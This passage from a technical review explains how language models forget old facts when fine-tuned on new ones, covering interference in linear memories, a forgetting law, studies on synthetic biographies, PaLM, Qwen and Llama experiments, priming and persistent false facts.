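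The extra parameters help because random rotations in a high-dimensional space leave the two tasks nearly orthogonal. If we wrote each number in every key twice, the memory would have twice as many weights, but the cosine similarities and the forgetting would stay the same. Goldfarb and Hand acknowledge that shuffled-pixel tasks are often regarded as a best case. Questions about two similar cities are closer to the opposite extreme, and the theorem doesn't imply that a wider model would make their keys less similar.

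### A forgetting law for many small writes

Bounds on squared error don't tell us which old facts a language model will get wrong. That depends on how the accumulated change in scores compares with each fact's margin. Kaplan and colleagues derived a rough law for this. They add up the cross-entropy writes for $M$ new facts, one step per fact, all with learning rate $\eta$. If the old fact's key overlaps the key of new fact $j$ by $\rho_j$, the score of candidate answer $y$ for the old key changes by

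$$\delta_y = \eta \sum_{j=1}^{M} v_y^\top (v_j - \bar v_j)\,\rho_j$$

where $v_j$ is the new answer's vector and $\bar v_j$ is the model's average prediction for that key before the write.

To analyze this sum, Kaplan and colleagues treat the answer vectors as random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. The change is then the sum of a bias, which is its average over the random choices, and a fluctuation, which is the remainder.

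Different random directions are orthogonal on average, so only direct matches contribute to the bias:

$$\mu_y = \eta \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big(\mathbf{1}[y = a_j] - p_{j}(y)\big)\,\rho_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the answer to new fact $j$, $\mathbf{1}[y = a_j]$ is 1 if that answer is $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_j(y)$ is the probability the model gave to $y$. If every new fact has a different answer, only one of them directly pushes Greece's score for Milan. The total probability subtracted from that score also stays small, provided the model did not already favour Greece for many of the new keys. The bias then stays bounded no matter how many facts training adds.

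The fluctuation comes from the small overlaps between random answer vectors, which are about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size and can have either sign. Each new fact therefore nudges every score by a random amount of roughly $\eta\rho_j/\sqrt{d}$. The nudges partly cancel, as the steps of a random walk do, and their squares add up. The variance is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\eta^2 S}{d}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \rho_j^2 = M\,\overline{\rho^2}$$

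$S$ is the accumulated overlap, the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the old one. Treating the fluctuation as Gaussian and ignoring the bias, Kaplan and colleagues arrive at

$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

where $m$ is the old fact's margin before fine-tuning and $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting rises with the learning rate and the accumulated overlap and falls with the margin and the dimension. Halving the overlaps makes up for four times as many facts.

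The table shows a small example with $d = 1{,}000$, a learning rate of 0.1 and an old fact with a margin of 0.4. The last column assumes a single rival answer and a margin that fluctuates with a standard deviation of exactly $\eta\sqrt{S/d}$.

| New facts | Typical overlap | $S$ | $\eta\sqrt{S/d}$ | Chance of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 25 | 0.016 | practically 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 2,500 | 0.16 | 0.6% |
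| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 0.16 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 250,000 | 1.6 | 40% |

A million new facts with keys far from the old key do as much damage as 10,000 with keys close to it. Kaplan and colleagues use the law only to rank conditions by how much forgetting to expect, so they would not endorse the percentages. The rankings in their fine-tuning experiments fit the law.

### Where the law's assumptions fail

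The derivation makes several simplifying assumptions. It treats the model's store of facts as one linear memory, although Kaplan and colleagues show that the same ordering holds if several layers each store a part. It holds the keys fixed, although fine-tuning moves them. It adds up the writes as if each started from the original model, so it doesn't account for later steps repairing earlier damage. It also treats answer vectors as random directions, although a model presumably represents Greece as more similar to Italy than to a chemical element.

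The data must also meet three conditions. The old fact's answer must not occur among the new answers, the new answers must all differ, and no answer may have a large total probability across the new keys before training. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data violate the first two. The new facts place invented locations in real countries, so the answers repeat, and the old facts' answers come from the same list.

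The bias can grow with the number of new facts because many of them share an answer. If a million new facts have 200 countries as their answers, each country is the answer to about 5,000 of them, and all of those facts push its score in the same direction. When the countries are evenly spread over similar keys, the right answer receives about the same push as its rivals, so the margin between them changes little. But if most of the new names that resemble Milan are in Greece, the margin for Milan changes a lot, because Greece receives a larger push than Italy.

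Kaplan and colleagues reply that the variance still rises with $S$, with a larger constant, as long as the pattern of repetition is fixed. But adding facts while the list of countries stays the same changes that pattern. The third condition is also hard to meet, because the model's probabilities for each new key add up to one. Over a million keys, the probabilities add up to a million, spread across 200 answers, so at least one answer must receive a total of 5,000 or more. The law is therefore better supported for comparing different overlaps at a fixed number of facts than for describing how forgetting grows from a thousand facts to a million.

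### Writes that take old keys into account

So far, every write has moved the weights along the new key, whatever else the memory held. Recursive least squares, a method from 1950, chooses a better direction. For each new pair it picks the weight change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert r - \Delta k_{new}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\lVert \Delta k_i \rVert^2 + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

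The first term is the error that remains on the new pair, whose residual is $r$. The sum runs over all earlier keys and penalises any change in what the memory returns for them, which is exactly the interference. The last term, with a small constant $\epsilon$, keeps the change from becoming too large. The solution is again an outer product,

$$\Delta = g\, r\,(P k_{new})^\top, \qquad P = \Big(\epsilon I + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

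where $g$ is a number that sets the size of the step. The new key appears only after multiplication by $P$, which shrinks the directions that old keys already occupy and leaves unused directions large. The method doesn't have to store the old keys one by one. It keeps $P$, a matrix with as many rows and columns as a key has numbers, and updates it after each write.

In the two-key example, $P$ turns (0.6, 0.8) into a vector that points almost exactly along (0, 1), which is at right angles to the first key. For a very small $\epsilon$, the write adds (0, −2) to the weights, taking them from (1, 0) to (1, −2). One pass reaches the point that the Kaczmarz method approaches over many cycles.

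Morrill and Zemel (2026), in *DeltaNet-PC*, compared three write rules in a model that stores a sequence in a small memory matrix as it reads. Each sequence had 256 tokens from a vocabulary of ten, and the keys had 256 dimensions, so the memory was full. After reading, the model had to reproduce the whole sequence from the start, using each recalled token to form the next key. Guessing would get 10% of the tokens right. In one test, they trained a separate model for each rule so that its keys could adapt to the rule. In another, they took the model trained with recursive least squares and changed only the write rule.

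| Write rule | Model trained with the same rule | Model trained with recursive least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 66% | 42% |
| Delta rule | 26% | 51% |
| Recursive least squares | 100% | 100% |

The ranking of the additive rule and the delta rule reverses between the two columns, so neither is better in general. The additive rule never weakens an old pair, but noise from the 255 other pairs builds up. The delta rule stores the latest pair exactly but weakens earlier ones. With random keys, the first pair's own write would contribute only about 37% of its value by the end of the sequence. Recall starts with that pair, and a wrong token there produces a wrong key for the next step, which probably explains part of the delta rule's low score.

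The delta rule makes fewer errors under lighter loads. In single runs with retrained models, Morrill and Zemel found that it recalled 97.8% of the answers when it had to retrieve 64 pairs from a longer stream, and 80.7% with 128 pairs of images. Recursive least squares scored 100% and 99.99% on the same tasks.

Recursive least squares can recall everything when there are 256 linearly independent keys in 256 dimensions, because some set of weights then fits every pair, and the method solves for those weights using all the keys so far. This requires a second matrix as large as the memory. With 512 tokens in the same 256 dimensions, the keys can't all be linearly independent, so in general no matrix fits every pair, and recall falls for recursive least squares too.

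## Do small networks trained from scratch lose old facts this way?

In the calculations so far, the memory's keys were given. A transformer computes its keys from text, and training changes both the keys and the matrices applied to them. To find out whether it still loses old facts through interference, researchers need to know exactly which facts it has already learned and which are new to it. That is very hard for a model trained on internet text, but easy for a small network trained only on text about invented people.

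### Biographies of invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. A program picked the attributes at random, except for the city of work, which depended on the employer. It stated each attribute in a sentence based on one of about 50 templates. Nothing else about a person predicts where they were born, so a model can name the birthplace reliably only if it has stored it.

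Models needed to see each person's facts in varied wording to answer questions about them reliably. A model trained on only one biography per person could learn to recite it and still fail almost every question about that person, even after training on questions about other people. When each person had several biographies in different words, the model stored nearly all the attributes in its representation of the name, where it could retrieve them to answer later questions.

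Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used this kind of data to study forgetting. They trained a transformer with 8 layers and 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 people, with sentences such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." The name and the type of attribute always came before the answer, and the tests used templates that were not in the training data.

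They compared the model's loss with a no-knowledge baseline, the lowest loss possible for a model that knows how common each answer is but nothing about any individual. If a fraction $q(a)$ of people have the answer $a$, the baseline is

$$L_0 = -\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)$$

For 200 equally common birthplaces, the baseline loss is $\log 200$, or 5.3. If a model gives a wrong city a probability of 95% and divides the remainder equally among the other 199, the right city gets 0.025% and the loss is 8.3. A loss above the baseline therefore indicates confident errors.

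### Collapse before learning

Zucchet and colleagues trained the model on the original 64,000 people for 16,000 steps, then fine-tuned it on between 1,000 and 16,000 new people, without any of the old biographies. Performance on the old people collapsed within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning. By then the model had learned very little about the new people, and learning them took much more training. The collapse was worse with more new people.

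The model's loss on people it had learned about earlier rose close to the no-knowledge baseline, but it still answered some questions about them correctly. An average loss can hide this remaining knowledge because confident errors raise it so much. If 40% of the old facts have a loss of 0.1 and the other 60% have a loss of 8.8, the average is 5.3, the same as for a model that knows nothing about anyone.

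In the two-fact memory, the old answer never changed faster than the new one, because each step passed on only 60% of the correction. One likely reason the transformer lost the old people before it learned the new ones is that it was training on thousands of new facts together. Each new fact's write also slightly affects every other fact, old or new. Suppose 4,000 new people have keys that overlap with one another and with the old keys by 0.05. If all their writes push in the same direction, their combined effect on any key is 200 times the effect of one person's write on that person's own key. If the directions are random, it is still about three times as large. The old answers can therefore change a lot before the model has stored the new ones, and the imbalance grows with the number of new people.

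Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, found a similar collapse in models that learned facts about 100,000 synthetic people and then about 20,000 more. Recall of the first group dropped suddenly. The models learned the second group faster than a model starting from scratch did, so earlier training helped them learn new facts but didn't protect the old ones. Their theory of a single-layer transformer suggests one source of overlap between new and old facts. In that theory, the model stores knowledge separately for each token of a name, so learning about a new person called John also changes its answers about every old John.

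Zucchet and colleagues then tried replay, mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data for 4,000 new people. They varied the replay weight, which is the chance of drawing a particular old person relative to a particular new one, from 2 down to 1/32. Because there were 16 times as many old people as new ones, a third of the training examples were about old people even at 1/32. The loss on old people still rose at the start, but continued training repaired part of the damage. Accuracy stayed above roughly 90% at every replay weight, presumably because most old facts had enough margin to absorb the rise in loss. Later, *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and Qiu, 2026) nearly eliminated forgetting by replaying text that the model had generated itself, provided the model had spare capacity.

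### Learning more about people already seen

To test whether the collapse resulted simply from writing many facts into the weights, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on facts about 128,000 people, of whom 8,000 "celebrities" each appeared eight times as often as anyone else. Afterward, the model answered confidently and correctly about the celebrities but got only about half of the facts about the other 120,000 people right. They then fine-tuned it on those 120,000 alone.

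Accuracy on the rarer people rose to nearly 70%, and accuracy on the celebrities stayed at about 99% even though they no longer appeared in the data. The model had learned, without a collapse, roughly as many facts as 20,000 complete biographies contain, which is more than the largest set of new people contained.

The comparison is imperfect because the model had already learned half of the facts in the fine-tuning data, so these examples acted partly as replay. The first round of training had also covered rare people and celebrities together, so the model may have developed keys that keep them apart. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the number of facts written causes the collapse. Whether the people appeared in earlier training seems to matter more.

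### Confident answers about unseen people

Zucchet and colleagues begin their explanation with the model's answers about people who were not in its original training data. They tested it on 16,000 such people throughout that training. Around the time the model began to recall the people in the data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about the others, and its loss on them rose above the no-knowledge baseline. It was less confident in these answers than in its answers about people in the data.

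When fine-tuning on new people begins, the model is therefore worse off than if it had no guesses about them. Zucchet and colleagues call this a "tough start". The model has to unlearn its wrong guesses as well as learn the right answers. They argue that this takes many steps, during which the model's existing knowledge deteriorates.

As with the invented city of Bergadena, correcting a confident wrong guess also lowers that answer's score for old facts with similar keys. Suppose the model guesses Shanghai for a new person because that person's key resembles the keys of people it learned about earlier who really are from Shanghai. The correction would then do the most damage to the facts about those earlier people.

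Zucchet and colleagues do not determine which old people influence the guess about a new one. They suggest that storing more people in a network of the same size would bring their keys closer together, making it harder to tell unseen people from known ones. Their evidence that overconfidence drives the collapse is indirect, because it rests on the order of events and the contrast with rare people. A stronger test would be to train the model to be unsure about unseen people first, then see whether fine-tuning does less damage.

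### Locating the damage

To name someone's birthplace, the model uses attention to carry information from the name to the point where the answer begins. If fine-tuning changed where the model attends, it could lose access to facts that its weights still held. This possibility was worth taking seriously because Zucchet and colleagues had earlier found that giving an untrained network the attention patterns of a trained one removed a long plateau at the start of learning.

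During a run with 4,000 new people and no replay, they measured how much attention went to the name and to the rest of the sentence, and how widely it was spread. These patterns barely changed while recall collapsed, so the researchers largely ruled out changes in attention as the cause.

Their second hypothesis was that new key-value pairs corrupt the old ones. To test whether this alone could produce the pattern, they built a network without attention. It had one hidden layer of 256 units, and its keys were random unit vectors in 64 dimensions. They trained it to match each of 8,192 keys to one of 30 values, then trained it on between 32 and 1,024 new pairs.

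The small network showed the same main patterns as the transformers. Its performance on old pairs dropped quickly while it learned the new ones more slowly, and larger sets of new pairs caused more forgetting. Replay also had a similar effect, and fine-tuning on pairs from the original training caused no comparable drop. Still, the forgetting was far from total, as accuracy on the old pairs stayed well above the 3% expected from guessing.

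The hidden layer makes unrelated random keys more alike, which helps explain why they interfere this much. Two random keys in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.125, positive or negative. The hidden units replace negative numbers with zero, so the vectors they pass to the second layer can't have a negative cosine similarity. In a wide layer with random weights, two orthogonal keys produce hidden vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.32. The second layer therefore starts with inputs that all overlap, although training can change how much.

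Zucchet and colleagues concluded that the transformer forgot mainly because its feed-forward layers changed. Their small network shows that a collapse doesn't require attention, but two systems can produce similar curves for different reasons. The stable attention patterns also don't rule out forgetting in the attention layers. An attention layer's query and key matrices determine which tokens the layer attends to, and its value and output matrices determine what information it passes on. Fine-tuning could leave the first pair almost unchanged while overwriting facts stored in the second.

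Palit and colleagues, who include Zucchet, later examined the transformer's weights. They trained a similar model with no feed-forward layers on two groups of 2,000 people, then fine-tuned it on 500 new people. Recall of one old group still fell to 12%, so a collapse doesn't require feed-forward layers either. They also trained a version with both attention and feed-forward layers. When its recall was lowest, they restored one set of weights at a time to its original values and measured how much of the common shift disappeared.

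| Weights restored | Share of the common shift removed |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 46% |
| Attention: value and output | 47% |
| Attention: query and key | 3% |

The first half of Zucchet and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds up well, because changes in where the model attends contribute little. But the second half is too narrow, because the weight updates that move the old representations are made to attention layers about as much as to feed-forward layers, at least in this model.

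In Palit and colleagues' experiments, recall of old facts collapsed only for people whose answers came from a different pool than the new people's answers. When the new answers came from both pools, recall declined slowly, and in the version with feed-forward layers it was still 94% after 1,000 steps. Zucchet and colleagues saw a rapid collapse even though they didn't separate the answers this way. Their model had learned facts about 64,000 people instead of 4,000 and had at least twice as many new people to learn, and either difference might explain why recall collapsed.

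### Switching between groups

Zucchet and colleagues also changed the training data more than once. They divided the 64,000 people into 4, 8 or 16 groups and trained a new network on one group after another. The network learned new groups more easily as training went on, probably because its attention patterns kept improving. But after each switch it forgot the earlier groups much faster than it learned the new one. Other runs, which alternated between two groups, supported the finding that more training on people the model has already seen does more good than harm.

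The learning rate, which fell gradually towards zero in most of these runs, strongly affected the outcome. Near the end of the run with eight groups, the steps were so small that the network learned little about the last group and remembered the second-to-last group better. But in a longer run with more groups of the same size, the repeated switches eventually removed the earlier knowledge despite the small steps. Switching often while the learning rate was high also made later groups harder to learn.

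At small learning rates, performance on an old group sometimes dropped after a switch and then improved, even though the network never saw that group again. Something similar happened in some of the fine-tuning runs without replay. Zucchet and colleagues did not explain this, but Palit and colleagues later traced a similar recovery to a shared shift that hides old facts and then partly reverses.

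## Does fine-tuning a language model on new facts make it wrong about old ones?

The facts a pretrained language model has learned best probably appeared thousands of times in its training data, in different wording, so they might be harder to overwrite than the biographies of invented people. To test this, researchers first have to find out which facts the model has learned.

### Sorting questions into known and unknown

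In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, knew before any fine-tuning. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the Wikidata database into questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They put each question to the model ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. They recorded the model's top answer and 16 more sampled with some randomness each time, for a total of 170 answers per question.

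| Category | How the model answered | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer right every time | 24% |
| Maybe known | Top answer right some of the time | 23% |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, but some sampled answers right | 17% |
| Unknown | All 170 answers wrong | 36% |

The first three categories count as known. The sorting isn't perfect, because a correct answer in different words counts as wrong. When the researchers checked 100 answers marked wrong, ten were paraphrases of the reference answer or differed from it in how specific they were. Still, their fine-tuned models got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right, so most of these facts do seem to have been missing.

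They decided against using invented facts, although these would have made the sorting unnecessary. A fact about an invented person has an unfamiliar subject, whereas most new facts in real data are about subjects that already appeared in the model's training data. Giving a real person an invented birthplace has a different problem, since the model may have already learned the true one, and fine-tuning would then replace a fact instead of adding one.

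Papers on this subject call the resulting errors hallucinations, which here means wrong answers to questions that the model used to answer correctly. The word usually covers any false statement by a model. Gekhman and colleagues use it for errors about facts that the model has lost and about facts that it still holds but fails to produce.

### The cost of learning unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions. They varied the share of unknown questions and kept everything else fixed, including the mix of question types. Each run made 50 passes through the data, enough for the model to learn all of it. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model could not have picked up the test answers during fine-tuning. Any difference in test scores between the fine-tuned models therefore had to come mostly from old facts.

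The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than they learned to answer the known questions. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes, when a model had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training data barely changed the result. After 50 passes, the models trained with unknown examples did clearly worse than those trained on the known examples alone, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples.

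A simple linear formula captures most of this pattern:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{kn}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{unk}}{N}$$

$N_{kn}$ and $N_{unk}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned so far, $N$ is the size of the training set, and accuracy is in percent. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy across all runs and passes. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. The measured accuracy of such a model fell by 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

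That understates the damage, because a third of the test questions were unknown to begin with and the model had no correct answers to lose on them. The damage is easier to see when the training set contains a single category and the test questions are also sorted by category. Each cell below gives test accuracy at the best stopping point and then after 50 passes.

| Fine-tuned only on | Highly known test questions | Maybe known test questions | All test questions |
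|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% | 40.5% → 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% | 43.6% → 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% | 39.2% → 35.4% |
| Unknown | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% | 37.5% → 25.8% |

After learning 6,142 unknown facts, a model missed 44% of the questions it had previously answered correctly every time. Training on weakly known facts also did considerable damage. This is roughly what we would expect from the cross-entropy update, since the residual is larger when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Training on maybe-known facts gave the best overall results and apparently taught the model to recall facts it was unsure of.

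Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues held out seven relations, such as who founded an organisation or who wrote a book, and accuracy on these dropped by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the relations in the training data. They suspect that the model had learned a habit of answering without knowledge, which is one of several competing explanations.

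A further run replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then got 61.8% of the questions it chose to answer right, and this figure did not fall with longer training. However, it answered only 59% of the test questions at its best point and 56% after 50 passes, so it got about 36% and later 34% of all the questions right. Without relabelling, the drop was larger, at 4.2 percentage points, but the model gave more correct answers at both stages.

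### A control without new facts

The 2024 experiment used one model, whose weights are not public. Kaplan and colleagues recreated the experiment in 2026 with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Their training set had 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and left out the categories in between. They measured forgetting on held-out old facts that were highly known and of the same four types, such as the capital of a place or the original language of a work.

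In the first one or two passes through the training data, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out old facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the new facts, accuracy on the old ones fell by about 15 points. The fall stopped once the model had finished learning the new facts. When the researchers trained the model without the new facts, accuracy on the held-out old facts stayed high and ended at 95.8%, compared with 78.0% in the run with new facts.

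This control matters because fine-tuning could make a model worse at questions outside the training set for reasons unrelated to new facts. It changes the weights, trains the model to reply in a particular format, and repeats a few thousand short questions many times. The control run had the same format, question types and learning rate, so none of these is enough to explain the fall in accuracy. It had only half as much data, and presumably fewer updates, but its accuracy wasn't trending downward, so there is no sign that more updates would have lowered it.

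The control doesn't show how new facts cause the damage, because it removes several possible causes at once. New facts require larger weight updates than familiar ones, introduce unfamiliar subjects, and reward the model for answering questions about things it hasn't learned.

Two larger models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, showed the same pattern. Their accuracy on held-out old facts ended at about 85%, 11 to 12 points lower than without new facts.

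Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew less securely. Kaplan and colleagues also tested held-out maybe-known facts, which a model recalls with some prompts and misses with others. The small Qwen model's accuracy on these fell from about 64% to 43%, and the two larger models each lost 18 to 19 points. Such facts presumably have a small margin.

The pattern was different for weakly known facts. The small model got about 15% to 17% of them right before fine-tuning, 4% or 5% after the run without new facts, and about 14% after the run with new facts. The 2024 results were similar. After 50 passes, a model trained only on highly known facts got 8.5% of the weakly known test questions right, while one trained only on unknown facts got 12.2%. Fine-tuning on familiar facts therefore protects what a model knows well, but it can make weakly known facts harder to recall.

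### Ordinary instruction data

People usually fine-tune a model on sample conversations or instructions, which may include new facts, rather than on thousands of bare facts. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. Accuracy on held-out old facts was 82.0% before fine-tuning and 79.5% after, a net loss of 2.6 points. The final accuracy was 7.4 points below the highest value that any of their Alpaca runs reached. Much of the forgetting cancelled an early gain, so someone who compared the model only before and after fine-tuning would see little of it.

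In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the responses in instruction data into individual claims. They asked the base model, Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters, several questions about each claim to sort the claims into known and unknown. They then built three training sets with the same prompts, in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known. After fine-tuning a model on each set, they had each model write biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

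| Known share of factual claims in training | Claims supported | Supported claims in total | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Training only on known claims made the biographies more accurate, but the model also refused to write about 214 of the 500 people and produced the fewest correct statements. Some of the improvement probably came from skipping obscure people. Accuracy was almost the same whether half or none of the training claims were known, so the relationship doesn't look linear here. Accuracy also reflects more than forgetting, because a false claim may concern something the base model never knew. So this experiment supports the advice to avoid unknown facts in instruction data, but it is weaker evidence that such facts damage the model's knowledge of old ones.

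### New text that surfaces in the wrong place

A lower score on old questions gives little information about what the model answers instead. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, looked for traces of the new text in unrelated answers. One of their texts associates joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin, often in place of an answer it had given with high confidence. The researchers call this priming, a term from psychology.

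Their dataset, Outlandish, has 1,320 short texts, most of them written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each ends in one of 12 keywords, which are colours, places, jobs or foods. The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain facts to far-fetched stories to scrambled words. The researchers taught a model one text at a time by inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data. They then gave the model the openings of unrelated sentences on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is", and measured how many times more likely the keyword had become.

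They compared eight measurements made before training, including the length of the text and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword at its place in the text. Texts whose keyword had a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, while those above this level caused very little. The relationship held in models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families. It also held among texts with the same keyword, which were all tested with the same openings, so the fact that rare words have more room to become likely can't be the whole explanation.

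A correlation of this kind could have some other cause, so Sun and colleagues changed the probability directly. They had Gemini rewrite the 48 texts that caused the most priming so that each led up to its surprising word. The new version of a text that called ripe bananas vermilion first described a bright red-orange colour. The rewrites made the words much less surprising, and priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. The models still learned the original texts.

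Priming needs little exposure. The relationship appeared after three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart. It was much weaker when the test opening had a different theme, such as a question about jobs after a text about colours. It was also weaker when the text was put in the prompt, with no change to the weights.

This fits the overlapping-keys explanation fairly well, since two sentences that are both completed by a colour probably have similar keys. A surprising word also needs a larger total change in its score. If the size of that change alone explained priming, priming should grow in step with how well the model learns the text. Sun and colleagues found that the two grew together in PaLM 2 during the first five updates, but not in Llama or Gemma, and they regard the mechanism as unsolved.

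They also found a way to reduce priming that the linear memory gives no reason to expect. After training, they reversed the largest 8% of the weight changes. In PaLM 2, this cut priming by a median of 96% and left the model's memory of the new text largely intact.

### Facts from one round of fine-tuning, lost in the next

Developers often fine-tune a model more than once, so facts that were new in one round become old facts in the next. In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until it reproduced them all correctly. They then trained it on a second dataset and tested it on the first. They did this with three kinds of facts: random pairs of eight-character strings, questions about obscure subjects from the PopQA dataset, and trivia questions from TriviaQA.

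The table shows how many of the first facts the model retained. LAMA is a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| First facts | After LAMA | After new facts (average of four datasets) | After GSM8K | After chat, code or mathematics (average of five datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 2.1% | 13.5% | 24.4% | 38.9% |
| PopQA | 7.7% | 47.0% | 19.0% | 58.4% |
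| TriviaQA | 4.3% | 39.8% | 9.4% | 57.9% |

These losses are far larger than the 15 points in the experiment with pretrained facts. The model was trained on the first set only briefly, probably in one wording, and its margins on those facts may have been small. The random strings, which resemble nothing in its earlier training, fared worst.

On average, training on later facts damaged earlier ones more than training on chat, code or mathematics did, and LAMA did the most damage. Chen and colleagues attribute this to similarity, since two sets of facts are more alike than a set of facts and a set of programming problems. Two results fit this explanation less well. More questions from PopQA should resemble the first PopQA questions at least as closely as LAMA does, yet the model kept 49.8% of the first facts after training on them. GSM8K contains no facts to memorise, yet it damaged the PopQA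 and TriviaQA facts more than most of the factual datasets did. The damage also depends on the model. After training on LAMA and two other factual datasets, Mistral 7B kept about 83% of its PopQA and TriviaQA facts, while Llama 3, a model of similar size, kept 46% and 38%.

With later facts, replaying a tenth of the first facts during the second stage brought the random strings back to only 41.6%. Replay worked better in Zucchet and colleagues' small networks, where training could revisit any of the old people. Here, nine-tenths of the old facts never reappeared, and relearning one random string does little to restore another.

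Chen and colleagues had more success with data that contained none of the first facts. Their method, REMIX, mixes sequences of random words into the first stage of training and general text from the Knowledge Pile corpus into the second, using twice as much added data as facts. REMIX raised the average share of first facts that survived later training on new facts from 13.5% to 53.2% for random strings, from 47.0% to 84.9% for PopQA and from 39.8% to 88.9% for TriviaQA.

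They explain the effect with gradients. To a first approximation, a second-stage update raises the loss on the first facts by

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{first} \cdot \nabla L_{second}$$

so the first facts suffer when the two gradients point in opposing directions, and mixing in other data can bring them closer together. This can't be the full account, because the model had already reduced its loss on the first facts almost to zero. Their gradient was therefore also close to zero when the second stage began, and the approximation predicts almost no change at first.

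The right mixture also depends on the training that comes later. Adding Knowledge Pile text to the first stage alone protected PopQA facts against later training on chat, code and mathematics, raising the average from 58.4% to 82.2%. When the later training taught more facts, the same addition lowered the average from 47.0% to 17.5%. Someone who uses this method therefore has to guess what the next round of training will be. For Mistral's TriviaQA facts, which were in little danger of being forgotten, REMIX slightly lowered retention, from 83.2% to 80.5%.

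### False facts that last

Some new facts survive later training surprisingly well. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, wrote five paragraphs of claims that contradict common knowledge, each in 200 wordings. They added these paragraphs to the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model, then continued fine-tuning without them. They describe the false facts as lasting through tens of thousands of updates. In the runs they present in detail, the model still retained the false facts about 10,000 updates after it was last trained on them.

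After only ten presentations of a false paragraph, the model still retained some of its main keywords 10,000 updates later. The researchers also made two other versions of each paragraph, one that used the same keywords in sensible ways and one with the words in random order. The model forgot both much sooner. Surprise alone can't explain the difference, since scrambled text is at least as surprising as a false claim. The false paragraphs also caused more priming. After a model learned that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, it also gave 79 for their running speed and the distance they travelled.

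Very different conditions may explain why this memory lasted while Chen and colleagues' experiments found heavy losses. The PaLM model had to retain one false paragraph, seen in many wordings, rather than 2,000 separate facts. Its later training was on general instructions, usually with only two examples per update, so 10,000 updates covered about 20,000 examples. The test was also easier, because the model received the paragraph up to each keyword and had to predict only the next token.

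Sun and colleagues compared the total weight change from learning a false fact with that from later training on ordinary fine-tuning data and found a cosine similarity of only 0.003. The weight changes from two successive blocks of training on the same false fact had a similarity of 0.88. The ordinary training apparently moved the weights in directions that had little to do with the false fact, so it neither reinforced the fact nor overwrote it.

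More training on unrelated data may therefore not remove a false fact. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a model and, every 500 updates, kept only the largest 15% of the weight changes and discarded the rest. This erased nearly all memory of the false facts and left performance on the fine-tuning task largely unaffected.

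## Is the cause overlap between facts, a full memory or a habit of guessing?

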